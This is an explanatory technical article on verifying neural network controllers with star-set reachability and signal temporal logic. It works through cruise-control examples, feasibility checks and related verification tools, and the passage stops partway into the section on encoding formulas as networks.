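# Verifying temporal logic and probabilistic requirements of neural network controllers with star sets

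## Neural control loops, star sets and temporal requirements

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, by turning measurements into commands many times a second. Verifying a controller means proving a statement about every trajectory that the controlled system can follow from a given set of starting states, whereas testing covers only the trajectories that someone has tried. The verification methods described here compute, step by step, the set of states the system may occupy, and compare those sets with a written requirement. Star sets represent these sets in a form that keeps the amount of computation low. Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements in which timing matters. When starting states and disturbances are random, the same methods can also give the probability that the requirement holds.

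### The loop

A neural control loop consists of a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and a neural network that controls it. At each control step, a sensor measures the plant's state, the network computes a command from the measurement, and an actuator applies that command until the next step. The plant's state changes in response, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

Adaptive cruise control is the example throughout. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of 12 benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that is following a lead car. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives the driver's set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command. The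 distance in metres must never fall below 10 + 1.4 × the car's own speed in m/s. In the benchmark the lead car suddenly brakes, and the rule must hold for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. At the start the lead car is between 79 and 100 metres ahead and the required distance is at most 52.3 metres, so every starting state has more than 26 metres to spare.

A proof about such a loop covers only the plant model it uses. In *NNV*, a paper on the verification tool of that name, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed a harsher version with harder braking and a starting distance of 59 to 62 metres. With a linear plant model, they proved the rule for lead-car speeds from 27 to 30 m/s and found violations below 27. With a nonlinear model that included a small friction term, they found violations in every speed band they tried. They attributed these violations to the mismatch with the linear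 model, on which they had trained the network.

### Star sets

A star set is the set of points

x = c + Vα, for all α with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is a centre point, the columns of V are directions, and α is a list of coefficients called predicate variables, which must satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that every bounded convex polyhedron can be written in this form. Analysis with star sets relies mainly on two operations, which a two-dimensional example illustrates.

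Suppose the following car is 54 to 58 metres behind the lead car and drives at 29 to 31 m/s. As a star, this set has centre (56, 30), directions (2, 0) and (0, 1), and two predicate variables that each range from −1 to 1, so gap = 56 + 2α₁ and speed = 30 + α₂. Every state in the set obeys the distance rule, but the worst does so narrowly, with a gap of 54 metres where the rule requires 53.4.

Now let one second pass in which the lead car drives at 28 m/s and neither car changes speed. The new gap is the old gap plus 28 minus the speed, and the speed stays the same. This is an affine map, y = Wx + b, where W has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and b = (28, 0). To apply an affine map to a star, one replaces c by Wc + b and V by WV, and leaves the inequalities alone. The new centre is (54, 30) and the new directions are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), so

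gap = 54 + 2α₁ − α₂, speed = 30 + α₂.

The rectangle has become a slanted parallelogram, because faster cars have closed more of the gap.

The second operation is intersection with a half-space, the region Hx ≤ g on one side of a straight boundary. For points of a star, this condition becomes one more inequality on the predicate variables, HVα ≤ g − Hc. The centre and the directions stay the same. The states on or beyond the limit of the distance rule satisfy gap − 1.4 × speed ≤ 10. Substituting the expressions above gives 2α₁ − 2.4α₂ ≤ −2. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, decides whether any α satisfies both this and the old inequalities. Here the solutions fill a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.2, 1).

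Because each value of α still refers to the same starting state, these corners correspond to gaps of 54 metres at 30 m/s, 54 metres at 31 m/s, and 56.4 metres at 31 m/s. Every state inside that triangle obeys the rule at the start and breaks it one second later, and the triangle contains all the initial conditions that lead to this violation.

### Passing a star through the network

A feedforward network alternates affine maps with an activation function. The usual choice in this work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which each neuron applies to one coordinate. Star sets can represent the result of an affine map exactly, but ReLU is harder to handle because its slope changes at zero.

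If a coordinate is nonnegative over the whole star, the neuron is active and the star passes through unchanged. If the coordinate is never positive, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero, so the matching entry of c and the matching row of V are set to zero. If the coordinate takes both negative and positive values, exact analysis splits the star where the coordinate is zero and applies the active rule to the nonnegative part and the inactive rule to the other.

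Tran and colleagues illustrate the cut with a square whose coordinates x₁ = α₁ and x₂ = α₂ both run from −1 to 1. Applying ReLU to x₁ produces two stars. One has the extra inequality α₁ ≥ 0 and is the right half of the square. The other has α₁ ≤ 0 and collapses onto the line x₁ = 0. The collapsed star adds no new points to the output, because it coincides with the left edge of the first star, but its inequalities cover half of all the inputs. Discarding it would leave the output set unchanged but lose track of those inputs, which would invalidate a later calculation of probabilities.

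Each cut can double the number of stars, so a network with N ReLU neurons may yield 2^N stars, or about 10^30 for the cruise controller's hundred neurons. Tran and colleagues stress that the number is usually much smaller, because many neurons are active or inactive over the whole input set and need no cut. Their algorithm first finds the range of each coordinate, then splits only where necessary. Other remedies, listed in VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, a documentation page for the NNV tool, are to discard empty stars early, process the branches in parallel, and start from smaller input sets.

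Over-approximate analysis avoids the cut. Suppose the input x of a neuron ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. The output y becomes a new predicate variable, subject to three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Approximate star methods enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle. If a neuron's input ranges from l = −1 to u = 1, for example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0, although the true output is 0. Each input star produces one output star, with one more variable and three more inequalities for each neuron enclosed this way. The output star contains every real output, along with some that the network can never produce.

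If an over-approximate set avoids all unsafe states, the system is safe. If the set touches an unsafe state, the contact may come only from the excess added by the triangles, so the result is "unknown" unless a simulation finds a real violation. Exact sets show whether the system is safe and, if it isn't, yield every counterexample. In *NNV*, Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For one safety property, the exact method proved 42 networks safe and 3 unsafe in 1,371 seconds. The triangle method took 52 seconds, but it proved only 29 safe and left 16 undecided.

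### One turn of the loop

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, put these pieces together for a plant that is linear and moves in discrete steps, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, where u is the control input. The current states form a star with centre c and directions V. An affine map turns it into the star of measurements, and the network turns that into one or more stars of control inputs. Take one of these, with centre c′ and directions V′. The next states that belong to it form the star with

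centre Ac + Bc′, directions AV + BV′, and the inequalities of the control star.

The directions can be added column by column because both stars use the same predicate variables. A given α represents both a state and the command that the network computes in that state. The control star's inequalities include those of the state star and any added by the ReLU cuts, so they define exactly the states that lead to these commands.

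A one-dimensional example shows how much error comes from ignoring the link between state and command. Let e be the car's speed in excess of the set speed, between −1 and 1 m/s, and let the network be a single neuron that brakes when the car is too fast: u = −0.5 × ReLU(e). The plant adds the command to the speed, so the next excess is e + u. If the initial excess is α, the next excess is 0.5α for α ≥ 0 and α for α ≤ 0, so the exact range is −1 to 0.5. If the analyst instead adds the range of commands, −0.5 to 0, to the range of states as if they were independent, the result is −1.5 to 1, because this allows a slow car to brake hard and a fast car not to brake at all. The error accumulates, and after 50 steps this calculation allows an excess as low as −26 m/s, while the true range is from −1 to practically 0.

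The example also has only two traces, compared with 2^50 in the worst case. A trace is the sequence of reachable sets over time along one combination of active and inactive neurons. The star with α ≥ 0 stays nonnegative throughout the run and the star with α ≤ 0 stays nonpositive, so neither needs a second cut.

With real controllers, the number of stars tends to grow with every step. To reduce computation, Tran and colleagues replace all the stars of a step with one box that encloses them. The box needs new predicate variables, so its points can no longer be traced back to earlier states. This may be acceptable for a rule that must hold at every step, since each step can be checked separately. It works poorly for a requirement such as "if the car is too fast at step 3, it has slowed down by step 8", because the analyst must know which states at step 8 come from the fast ones at step 3.

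Star-set reachability analysis is exact only for discrete-time linear plants with ReLU or similar piecewise-linear networks. With smooth activation functions or nonlinear plants, it can only over-approximate the reachable states. A discrete-time set contains only the states at the sampling instants, so the analysis misses a violation that begins and ends between two samples.

### Signal temporal logic

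Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses requirements on real-valued quantities that change over time. For a sampled signal, a trajectory is a finite list of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The smallest formulas are predicates f(x) ≥ 0, where f assigns a number to each state. Larger formulas combine these predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and three temporal operators: G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Each temporal operator has an interval, written here as (a..b) and counted in steps from the present.

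At a step t, a formula is either true or false, and it also has a robustness ρ, a real number that measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

| Formula | True at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(xₜ) ≥ 0 | f(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
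| G(a..b) φ | φ is true at every step from t + a to t + b | minimum of ρ(φ, s) over those steps s |
| F(a..b) φ | φ is true at some step from t + a to t + b | maximum of ρ(φ, s) over those steps s |
| φ U(a..b) ψ | ψ is true at some step s from t + a to t + b, and φ at every step from t to s − 1 | maximum over s of the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the lowest ρ(φ, r) for r from t to s − 1 |

An implication φ → ψ is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ. A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative. If its robustness is zero, the formula may be either true or false.

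Suppose the cruise controller's safety margin, m = gap − 10 − 1.4 × speed, is 3, 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 at steps 0 to 4.

The distance rule is G(0..4) (m ≥ 0). Its robustness is the minimum of the five values, −0.5, so the trajectory breaks the rule by half a metre. The formula F(0..4) (m ≥ 2) holds if the margin reaches two metres at some point. Subtracting 2 from each value gives 1, −1, −2.5, −1.5 and 0, so the formula's robustness is the maximum, 1.

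A less strict rule, G(0..3) (m < 0 → F(0..1) (m ≥ 0)), allows the margin to become negative if it is nonnegative again by the next step. At each step, the implication's robustness is the larger of the current margin and the next one, which gives 3, 1, 0.5 and 2 for steps 0 to 3. The minimum is 0.5, so the trajectory satisfies this rule with a robustness of half a metre. The time bounds of nested operators add up, so evaluating this formula, with bounds of 3 and 1, requires the signal up to step 4.

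For "until", the formula (m ≥ −1) U(2..4) (m ≥ 1) requires the margin to stay at or above −1 until it reaches 1 at one of the steps 2 to 4. Arrival at step 2 scores −1.5 and arrival at step 3 scores −0.5, because the margin is still below 1. At step 4 the margin exceeds its target by 1, and its lowest earlier value was 0.5 above the floor of −1. The smaller of these two numbers, 0.5, is the formula's robustness.

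Robustness guarantees that the truth of the formula cannot change if every predicate's value changes by less than |ρ|. But it is a crude summary. A car that is half a metre too close for one step gets the same score as one that stays half a metre too close for the whole trip. When a formula mixes metres with metres per second, the minimum compares numbers in different units, so the result depends on how the engineer has scaled them.

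### Reach-avoid and what lies outside it

Much of the work on control loops deals with reach-avoid requirements: get to a goal region and stay out of an unsafe one. In STL, over T steps, this is

G(0..T) ¬unsafe ∧ F(0..T) goal.

In the navigation benchmark of the 2026 competition, for example, a robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle where x and y are both between 1 and 2, and must be in a goal square around the origin after 6 seconds. With a control step of 0.2 seconds, this is 30 steps, so the goal requirement becomes F(30..30) goal. The robustness of avoiding the obstacle at one moment is the largest of 1 − x, x − 2, 1 − y and y − 2, because the robot only needs to be clear of the obstacle on one side.

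Three kinds of requirement do not fit this mould. For cruise control, with steps of 0.1 seconds, they might read as follows.

- A deadline after a trigger: whenever the lead car brakes harder than 1 m/s², the following car brakes within half a second. G(0..45) (lead acceleration ≤ −1 → F(0..5) (own acceleration ≤ −0.5)).
- Recovery within a time: if the distance rule fails, it holds again within two seconds. G(0..30) (m < 0 → F(0..20) (m ≥ 0)).
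- Persistence: at some point in the first three seconds the speed settles between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s and stays there for two seconds. F(0..30) G(0..20) (29.5 ≤ speed ≤ 30.5).

Reach-avoid requirements specify which fixed regions a trajectory must visit and which it must avoid. In the deadline and recovery formulas, the clock starts at an event that happens at different times on different trajectories and never happens on some. Persistence requires an unbroken stay in a region, not just a visit. An engineer can express such requirements in reach-avoid form by adding a counter to the plant's state, such as the time since the lead car braked, and declaring large counts unsafe. But a counter that resets itself makes a linear plant nonlinear, so the exact analysis described above no longer applies.

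The competition's benchmarks for neural control loops include few complex temporal requirements. Of the 12 that Sasaki and colleagues describe, six require only that the state stay within safe limits or out of an unsafe region: cruise control, vertical collision avoidance, a double pendulum, an airplane, attitude control and spacecraft docking. A cart with a rotating weight has one requirement of this type and another that it reach a target within 5 seconds. A unicycle must reach its target within 10 seconds. A single pendulum, a quadrotor and a pole on a cart must settle in a region and stay there, which is a form of persistence. But for the pendulum and the pole, the time window is fixed in advance, so the formula is a plain "always" with a delayed start. Navigation is the only reach-avoid task, and no benchmark requires a response to a trigger.

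With requirements this simple, a tool can examine the reachable set at each time step separately. For the unicycle, JuliaReach proved that all states reachable at second 10 lie inside the target, without tracking which initial state led to which final state. All four tools in the 2026 edition verified the cruise controller, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. None of the four is based on star sets. The star-set tool NNV took part a year earlier, on the same 12 benchmarks, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

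*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers another category of the same competition, where the formulas do include triggers and deadlines. One of its systems is a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Between seconds 1 and 37, whenever the position error exceeds a tolerance, it must return to within the tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second, so a single formula combines a trigger, a recovery time and persistence. But the tools in this category are for falsification. They simulate the system repeatedly, many of them guided by robustness, to find an input that violates the requirement. If they find none, the requirement could still fail on inputs they did not try.

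## Writing the formula and checking it for every possible trajectory

A verifier proves the formula that someone typed in, which may differ from the requirement that person had in mind. Conditional sentences are especially easy to get wrong. Take "if the distance is unsafe, it stays unsafe for five steps", and write u for "the distance is unsafe". The direct translation is

G(0..T) (u → G(0..5) u).

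Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, a set of slides, puts nearly the same English sentence next to another formula:

F(0..T) (u ∧ G(0..5) u).

The first formula applies at every step but imposes a requirement only when the distance is unsafe. The second is true if one long unsafe spell occurs anywhere in the run. A trajectory that always keeps a safe distance therefore satisfies the first formula but not the second.

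Even the direct translation is stricter than it looks. If the distance is unsafe at step 4, the formula requires it to be unsafe at step 5. The same rule then applies at step 5, and so on, so the distance can never become safe again before the end of the run. Someone who means that every unsafe spell lasts at least six samples (the first and five more) has to start the clock when the spell begins:

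G(0..T−1) ((¬u ∧ G(1..1) u) → G(1..6) u).

Here G(1..1) u means that the distance is unsafe at the next step. A trajectory that is already unsafe at step 0 needs a clause of its own. For T = 10, all three formulas depend on steps 0 to 15, and four simple trajectories are enough to tell them apart:

| Unsafe steps | Direct translation | Tran's formula | Clock starts with the spell |
|---|---|---|---|
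| none | true | false | true |
| 4 only | false | false | false |
| 4 to 11 | false | true | true |
| 4 to 15 | true | true | true |

Working through a table like this takes a few minutes, much less than a verification run on the wrong formula.

Tran's formula describes a failure. Its negation, G(0..T) F(0..5) ¬u, is a recovery requirement: a safe distance must return within five steps. For an adaptive cruise controller, the slides give the formula's probability as about 3.4 in a billion for T = 10, 1.9% for T = 20 and 1.2% for T = 30. The first number means that the distance almost never stays unsafe for long, although the English sentence makes it look like the probability of meeting a rule that is almost always broken.

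The last number is surprising because the probability cannot fall as T grows. A trajectory with a long unsafe spell that begins in the first 20 steps also has one that begins in the first 30. Either the calculations differed in their starting set or in how they treated the end of the run, or one of the numbers is wrong. Widening the window of an "eventually" and checking that the probability does not fall is another easy test that can catch errors in the computation as well as in the formula.

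### Why testing each set separately is not enough

Once the formula is right, the verifier has to evaluate it on infinitely many trajectories. For a plain safety rule, it is enough to test each reachable set separately. Formulas with "eventually" or "or" are harder to check, because different trajectories may satisfy them at different times or by meeting different alternatives.

Suppose the state is a single number x that starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and the plant flips its sign, so x₁ = −x₀. The requirement is F(0..1) (x ≥ 0). Every trajectory satisfies it, at step 0 if x₀ is nonnegative and at step 1 if x₀ is negative. But the reachable set at both steps is the interval from −1 to 1, which does not lie entirely in x ≥ 0, so a tool that tests each step's set separately cannot prove the requirement.

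The separate test is sound, because if one of the two sets did lie in x ≥ 0, every trajectory would satisfy the formula at that step. But the test is incomplete. It passes only if all trajectories succeed at the same step, while the formula allows different trajectories to succeed at different steps, so the test misses some true formulas.

More precise sets would not help, because both sets are already exact. What the separate test loses is the link between them. The values −0.5 at step 0 and −0.5 at step 1 both lie in their sets, but no trajectory of the system contains both. Star sets keep the link through their shared predicate variable α. The first set is x₀ = α and the second is x₁ = −α, with α between −1 and 1. The requirement becomes

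α ≥ 0 or −α ≥ 0,

which holds for every α.

### The feasibility check

For larger systems, the verifier looks for a violation and tries to show that there is none. The procedure has four steps.

1. Negate the formula and push the negation inward until it applies only to predicates. "Not always" becomes "eventually not", "not eventually" becomes "always not", and "not (φ or ψ)" becomes "not φ and not ψ".
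2. Write out the temporal operators step by step, "eventually" as a chain of "or" and "always" as a chain of "and". Multiply out the result into a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a group of predicates, at particular steps, that must all hold for the violation to occur.
3. For every trace and every alternative, rewrite the predicates in terms of α. A predicate h·x ≤ g at step t becomes hVₜα ≤ g − hcₜ, where cₜ and Vₜ are the centre and the directions of the star at that step. Add the trace's own inequalities, Cα ≤ d.
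4. Use linear programming to find out whether any α satisfies all these inequalities. If no trace and no alternative has a solution, every trajectory satisfies the original formula. Any solution α fixes a starting state and all the states that follow it, and so gives a complete counterexample.

The inequalities in step 3 must come from the last time step that the formula covers. Stars from earlier steps lack the later ReLU cuts, so they admit values of α that belong to other traces.

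The car-following example shows both outcomes. The starting set was gap = 56 + 2α₁ and speed = 30 + α₂, with both variables between −1 and 1, and one second later the gap was 54 + 2α₁ − α₂. The safety margin, gap − 10 − 1.4 × speed, is then

m₀ = 4 + 2α₁ − 1.4α₂ at the start, and m₁ = 2 + 2α₁ − 2.4α₂ one second later.

One example is the requirement that a car with at least 3.5 metres to spare at the start still obeys the distance rule a second later, written m₀ ≥ 3.5 → m₁ ≥ 0. Over the whole set, m₀ runs from 0.6 to 7.4 and m₁ from −2.4 to 6.4, so testing each predicate separately leaves both undecided. The negation of the requirement has one alternative, m₀ ≥ 3.5 and m₁ < 0. But m₀ − m₁ = 2 + α₂, which is at most 3, so m₁ is at least 0.5 whenever m₀ is at least 3.5. The two inequalities therefore have no common solution, so the requirement holds.

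If the engineer lowers the threshold to 2 metres, there is a solution at α₁ = −0.3 and α₂ = 1. It represents a car driving at 31 m/s with a gap of 55.4 metres, exactly 2 metres more than the rule requires. One second later the gap is 52.4 metres, which is one metre too short.

The negation of m ≥ 0 is the strict inequality m < 0, but linear programs work with "less than or equal". The verifier can add a variable s to each predicate of the violation, require m + s ≤ 0, and maximise s. A violation exists only if s can be positive. In the sign-flip example, the two conditions are α + s ≤ 0 and −α + s ≤ 0. Adding them gives s ≤ 0, so no violation exists. The lowest robustness of any trajectory is the negative of the largest s over all traces and alternatives. Encoding the formula as a neural network is another way to compute this number.

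The negation of the recovery rule G(0..30) (m < 0 → F(0..20) (m ≥ 0)) has only 31 alternatives, one for each step at which an overlong violation may begin, but some formulas have far too many to list. To violate the persistence rule F(0..30) G(0..20) (29.5 ≤ speed ≤ 30.5), the speed must be too low or too high in at least one of the next 21 samples for each of 31 possible starting steps. This gives 42 choices per step, or about 10⁵⁰ alternatives in total. A program can avoid most of them by adding one predicate at a time and abandoning a combination as soon as it has no solution. It can also leave the choice to a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program with additional variables that may only be 0 or 1. The same growth affects the logic ProbStarTL, which computes probabilities from such alternatives.

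The check relies on each α fixing exactly one trajectory. Random or unknown disturbances can be included as extra predicate variables, one group for each time step. The problem is different when the control inputs still have to be chosen. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, compute the states from which some choice of control can satisfy a formula. They point out that intersecting the states that can reach A with the states that can reach B is not enough for "eventually A and eventually B", because a robot may have time to visit either place but not both. This problem does not arise with a fixed neural network controller, because the same trajectory has to satisfy both parts.

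### When the answer is exact and when it is "unknown"

The feasibility check determines whether every possible trajectory satisfies the formula if the reachable sets are exact, the predicates are linear and the formula has finite time bounds. For a neural control loop, exact sets require a discrete-time linear plant and a piecewise-linear network. The analysis must also keep the predicate variables from the first step of the formula to the last, so it cannot enclose the stars of a step in a box.

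With over-approximate sets, a proof remains valid, but a solution to the linear program may be spurious. In the one-neuron speed controller, for example, the excess speed e starts between −1 and 1, and its next value is e − 0.5y, where y = ReLU(e). Suppose the controller must never slow a car that is at or below the set speed, so e₁ ≥ e₀ whenever e₀ ≤ 0. The controller meets this requirement because y is zero for all such cars. But the triangle approximation allows any y from 0 to 0.5 at e₀ = 0. The linear program returns e₀ = 0 with y = 0.5, which gives e₁ = −0.25 and looks like a violation.

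The verifier can test this candidate by simulating the real loop from e₀ = 0. The simulation gives e₁ = 0, so the candidate is not a real violation. The result is still "unknown", since other starting states might violate the requirement. Splitting the neuron at zero resolves this case, because y is exactly zero on the inactive side and the violation has no solution. In a large network, the verifier must choose which neurons or parts of the starting set to split, and it may run out of time.

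### Earlier and parallel methods

*STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) turns the separate test into a logic called reachset temporal logic (RTL). Its basic statement, A p, means that every state in the current reachable set satisfies p. The paper translates an STL formula into such statements, joined by "and", "or" and shifts in time. A(p ∨ q) is weaker than A p ∨ A q, because some states of a set may satisfy p and the rest q. The translation therefore keeps alternatives at the same step inside one A and splits only alternatives at different steps into separate statements.

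For formulas in a suitable sampled form, Roehm and colleagues proved that this translation is sound and complete with respect to the sequence of sets. This completeness is weaker than completeness for the system itself. Suppose one trajectory fails φ at step 0 and another fails ψ at step 1. Joining the first trajectory's state at step 0 to the second's state at step 1 gives a path that passes through both sets and fails "φ or ψ". A check that uses only the sets must account for that path, even if the system can never follow it, so RTL rejects the sign-flip example.

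In return, checking an RTL formula takes little computation and works with sets from any reachability tool, including sets for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. In one example, a car must keep a speed of at least 10 m/s until it has crossed an intersection. Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula added only 0.15 seconds.

In *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kochdumper and Bak (2023) represent the reachable sets of linear systems with uncertain inputs as zonotopes, which are star sets whose variables all range freely from −1 to 1. Wherever a reachable set touches a region that the formula forbids, they compute which values of the variables may lead there. They take the union of these values when the formula requires several parts to hold together,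 and the intersection when any one part is enough. If no values remain, the formula holds.

To prove a violation, the algorithm runs the same check on the negated formula. This yields the values for which the original formula might hold, and a mixed-integer program searches for a value outside all of them. If the algorithm can prove neither satisfaction nor violation, it halves the time step and starts again. Kochdumper and Bak proved that this loop ends with the right answer unless the system lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula, in which case the loop runs forever.

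They tested their program on six standard benchmarks with 48 to 1,000 state variables, giving each one a formula that holds and a slightly altered one that fails. The program decided all 12 cases correctly, each in under a minute, while RTL rejected all 12, including the six that hold. In the largest benchmark, a state variable must either stay above 0.07 from second 3 to second 4 or fall below 0.07 between seconds 4 and 6. As in the sign-flip example, the reachable set as a whole satisfies neither half, but every initial state that fails the first half satisfies the second. None of these systems contains a neural network. A ReLU network adds cuts that divide the analysis into traces, and the verifier has to repeat the check on each one.

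Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2024), kept the separate test but made its results more informative. A predicate is true if every state in the reachable set satisfies it and false if none does. It is "unknown" if only some states satisfy it, in which case the program needs more precise sets. It is "inconclusive" if the program has not computed the set yet, in which case it needs to compute more time steps.

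Because the program updates its verdict as each new set arrives, it can stop early. In a driving example, a car has to avoid other vehicles for four seconds, and it has to move into the right-hand lane and stay there for one second. After computing one second of motion, the program rejected a plan to stay in the middle lane. It needed four seconds of motion to approve a lane change. When a car has to choose between plans while driving, rejecting one early leaves more time to examine the others.

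The distinction also prevents false alarms. For a bouncing ball, Lercher and Althoff tested a true formula about the ball coming within a centimetre of the ground. RTL returned "false", which a user could mistake for a real violation. The four-valued method returned "unknown", then proved the formula after they reduced the time step from 0.01 to 0.002 seconds.

When trajectories differ too much for a single set to be useful, one suggestion is to analyse parts of the starting set separately. In the sign-flip example, a cut at zero works because all nonnegative starts succeed at step 0 and all negative ones at step 1. A cut at 0.1 leaves the interval from −1 to 0.1 unresolved. The exact position of the cuts matters less if trajectories satisfy the formula by some margin. However, the number of parts can grow quickly with the number of state variables.

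Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, reduce the computation needed to make the sets more precise. They represent undecided truth values as the interval from 0 to 1 and carry them through the formula. Some of these values do not affect the result, since "true or undecided" is true and "false and undecided" is false. For the rest, markers identify the sets that caused the uncertainty, and the program recomputes only those sets more precisely. On a nonlinear oscillator, this greatly reduced the undecided portion of the result. Like every method that only tightens sets, it cannot help where the sets are exact and the uncertainty comes from the lost link between them.

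*STLmc* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2022) does not use reachable sets. It describes one unknown trajectory and its violation of the STL formula in a single logical formula. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for values of the real and true-or-false variables that satisfy this logical formula. Because the solver searches for a whole trajectory, it keeps the link between time steps.

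The guarantee holds only up to a maximum duration and a maximum number of changes along the trajectory. In experiments reported on the project's web page, POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, the limit was 20 changes for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for models with general differential equations. Users can also set a robustness threshold so that the tool reports trajectories that violate the formula or only narrowly satisfy it.

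Which method is faster depends heavily on the system. On a small linear example, Kochdumper and Bak's method took 0.25 seconds and STLmc took 1,462 seconds. On their larger benchmarks, STLmc gave no answer within an hour. These systems are linear, the kind their method is designed for. POSTECH compared STLmc with four reachability tools on simple safety rules. On a car model with trigonometric dynamics, STLmc finished within a minute, while the reachability tool Flow* exceeded the one-hour limit.

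A formula may change its meaning when moved between these tools, because they define "until" differently. For example, (speed > 0) U(0..5) (speed ≤ 0) is meant to express that a car keeps rolling until it stops. Roehm and colleagues and Kochdumper and Bak require the left side to hold up to, but not including, the moment when the right side becomes true. Lercher and Althoff also exclude the present moment from this requirement. Besset and colleagues require the left side to hold even at the moment when the right side becomes true, so no trajectory can satisfy their version of the formula, since the speed would have to be positive and nonpositive at once.

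### Between the sampling instants

A discrete-time check can miss events that begin and end between two samples. It may therefore accept a trajectory that violates an "always" requirement or reject one that satisfies an "eventually" requirement. If a rule requires a response to a triggering event, the check can also miss the trigger and so never test for the response.

Checking a rule only at the samples can miss a violation between them. Suppose the safety margin is 0.3 metres at two samples one second apart, and its second derivative is a constant 5 m/s² between them. Halfway through, the margin is 0.3 − 0.625 = −0.325 metres, so the car breaks the rule although both samples obey it. In general, if the second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude and the samples are h seconds apart, the margin dips at most Mh²/8 below the straight line between them. For the cruise controller's step of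 0.1 seconds and the same M, this is about 6 millimetres. An engineer who can prove such a bound can cover an "always" rule by requiring that much extra margin at every sample. Formulas with nested operators need more than this because their errors may go in both directions.

Reachability tools for continuous time solve the problem by computing a second kind of set, which contains every state the system may pass through during a time interval. Roehm and colleagues alternate the two kinds, with a set for time 0, one for the interval between times 0 and 1, one for time 1, and so on. To show that a predicate holds throughout an interval, they require every state in the interval's set to satisfy it. Lercher and Althoff also evaluate formulas on sets that cover whole intervals, as do Besset and colleagues. STLmc works with continuous trajectories directly and selects a finite number of time points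 that are enough to determine whether the formula is true.

Kochdumper and Bak show how to cover an interval without losing the link between time steps. They enclose two successive reachable sets in one convex set, then enlarge it to allow for changing inputs and for the curvature of the trajectories. The enlargement introduces error directions E₁, E₂ and so on, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1, but the original variables α keep their meaning. For an unsafe region Hx ≤ g, a value of α is suspicious if

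HVα ≤ g − Hc + |HE₁| + |HE₂| + …

This is the inequality from the feasibility check with a looser right-hand side. If it has no solution, no trajectory enters the region at any moment in the interval. If it has a solution, it may exist only because of the error terms. These terms shrink towards zero as the time step does, so repeatedly halving the step eventually leads to a decision.

The same construction works for a neural control loop with a linear plant. The network's command stays constant between control steps, so the construction only has to enclose the plant's motion. This makes the analysis inexact, and a violation with a very small margin may remain "unknown" at any given step size.

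Sampling is still useful when searching for a good design. In *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) look for system parameters that satisfy an STL formula. For example, they choose the masses, dimensions and control gains of a quadrotor that must hold its height. They simulate many trajectories with a coarse step of one second and adjust the parameters until all the samples satisfy the formula. They then compute reachable sets for continuous time and check them with the method of Lercher and Althoff. This proof is slower than the discrete-time evaluation used in the search, but it has to succeed only once.

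### Star Temporal Logic

The verification tool StarV supports temporal formulas on star sets through ProbStarTL, which assumes random starting states and works only in discrete time. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV* (2025), described a counterpart for sets without probabilities, called Star Temporal Logic, as under development, so the tool they presented did not include it. The mathematics it needs is the feasibility check above. StarV can compute the exact traces for a ReLU network and a discrete linear plant. To check whether a formula holds for every starting state, a user of the 2025 version would have to write code that negates the formula, substitutes the stars and runs the linear programs.

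## Computing a robustness interval by turning the formula into a network

The feasibility check needs a program that expands the formula into alternatives and runs a linear program for each one. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead writes the formula as a ReLU network that takes a trajectory as input and returns its robustness. The formula fixes every weight, so the network needs no training. Once this network is joined to the controller and a plant model, an ordinary network verifier can compute the range of robustness over all starting states.

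### From minima and maxima to neurons

Robustness consists of minima and maxima of predicate values, and one ReLU neuron is enough for either:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

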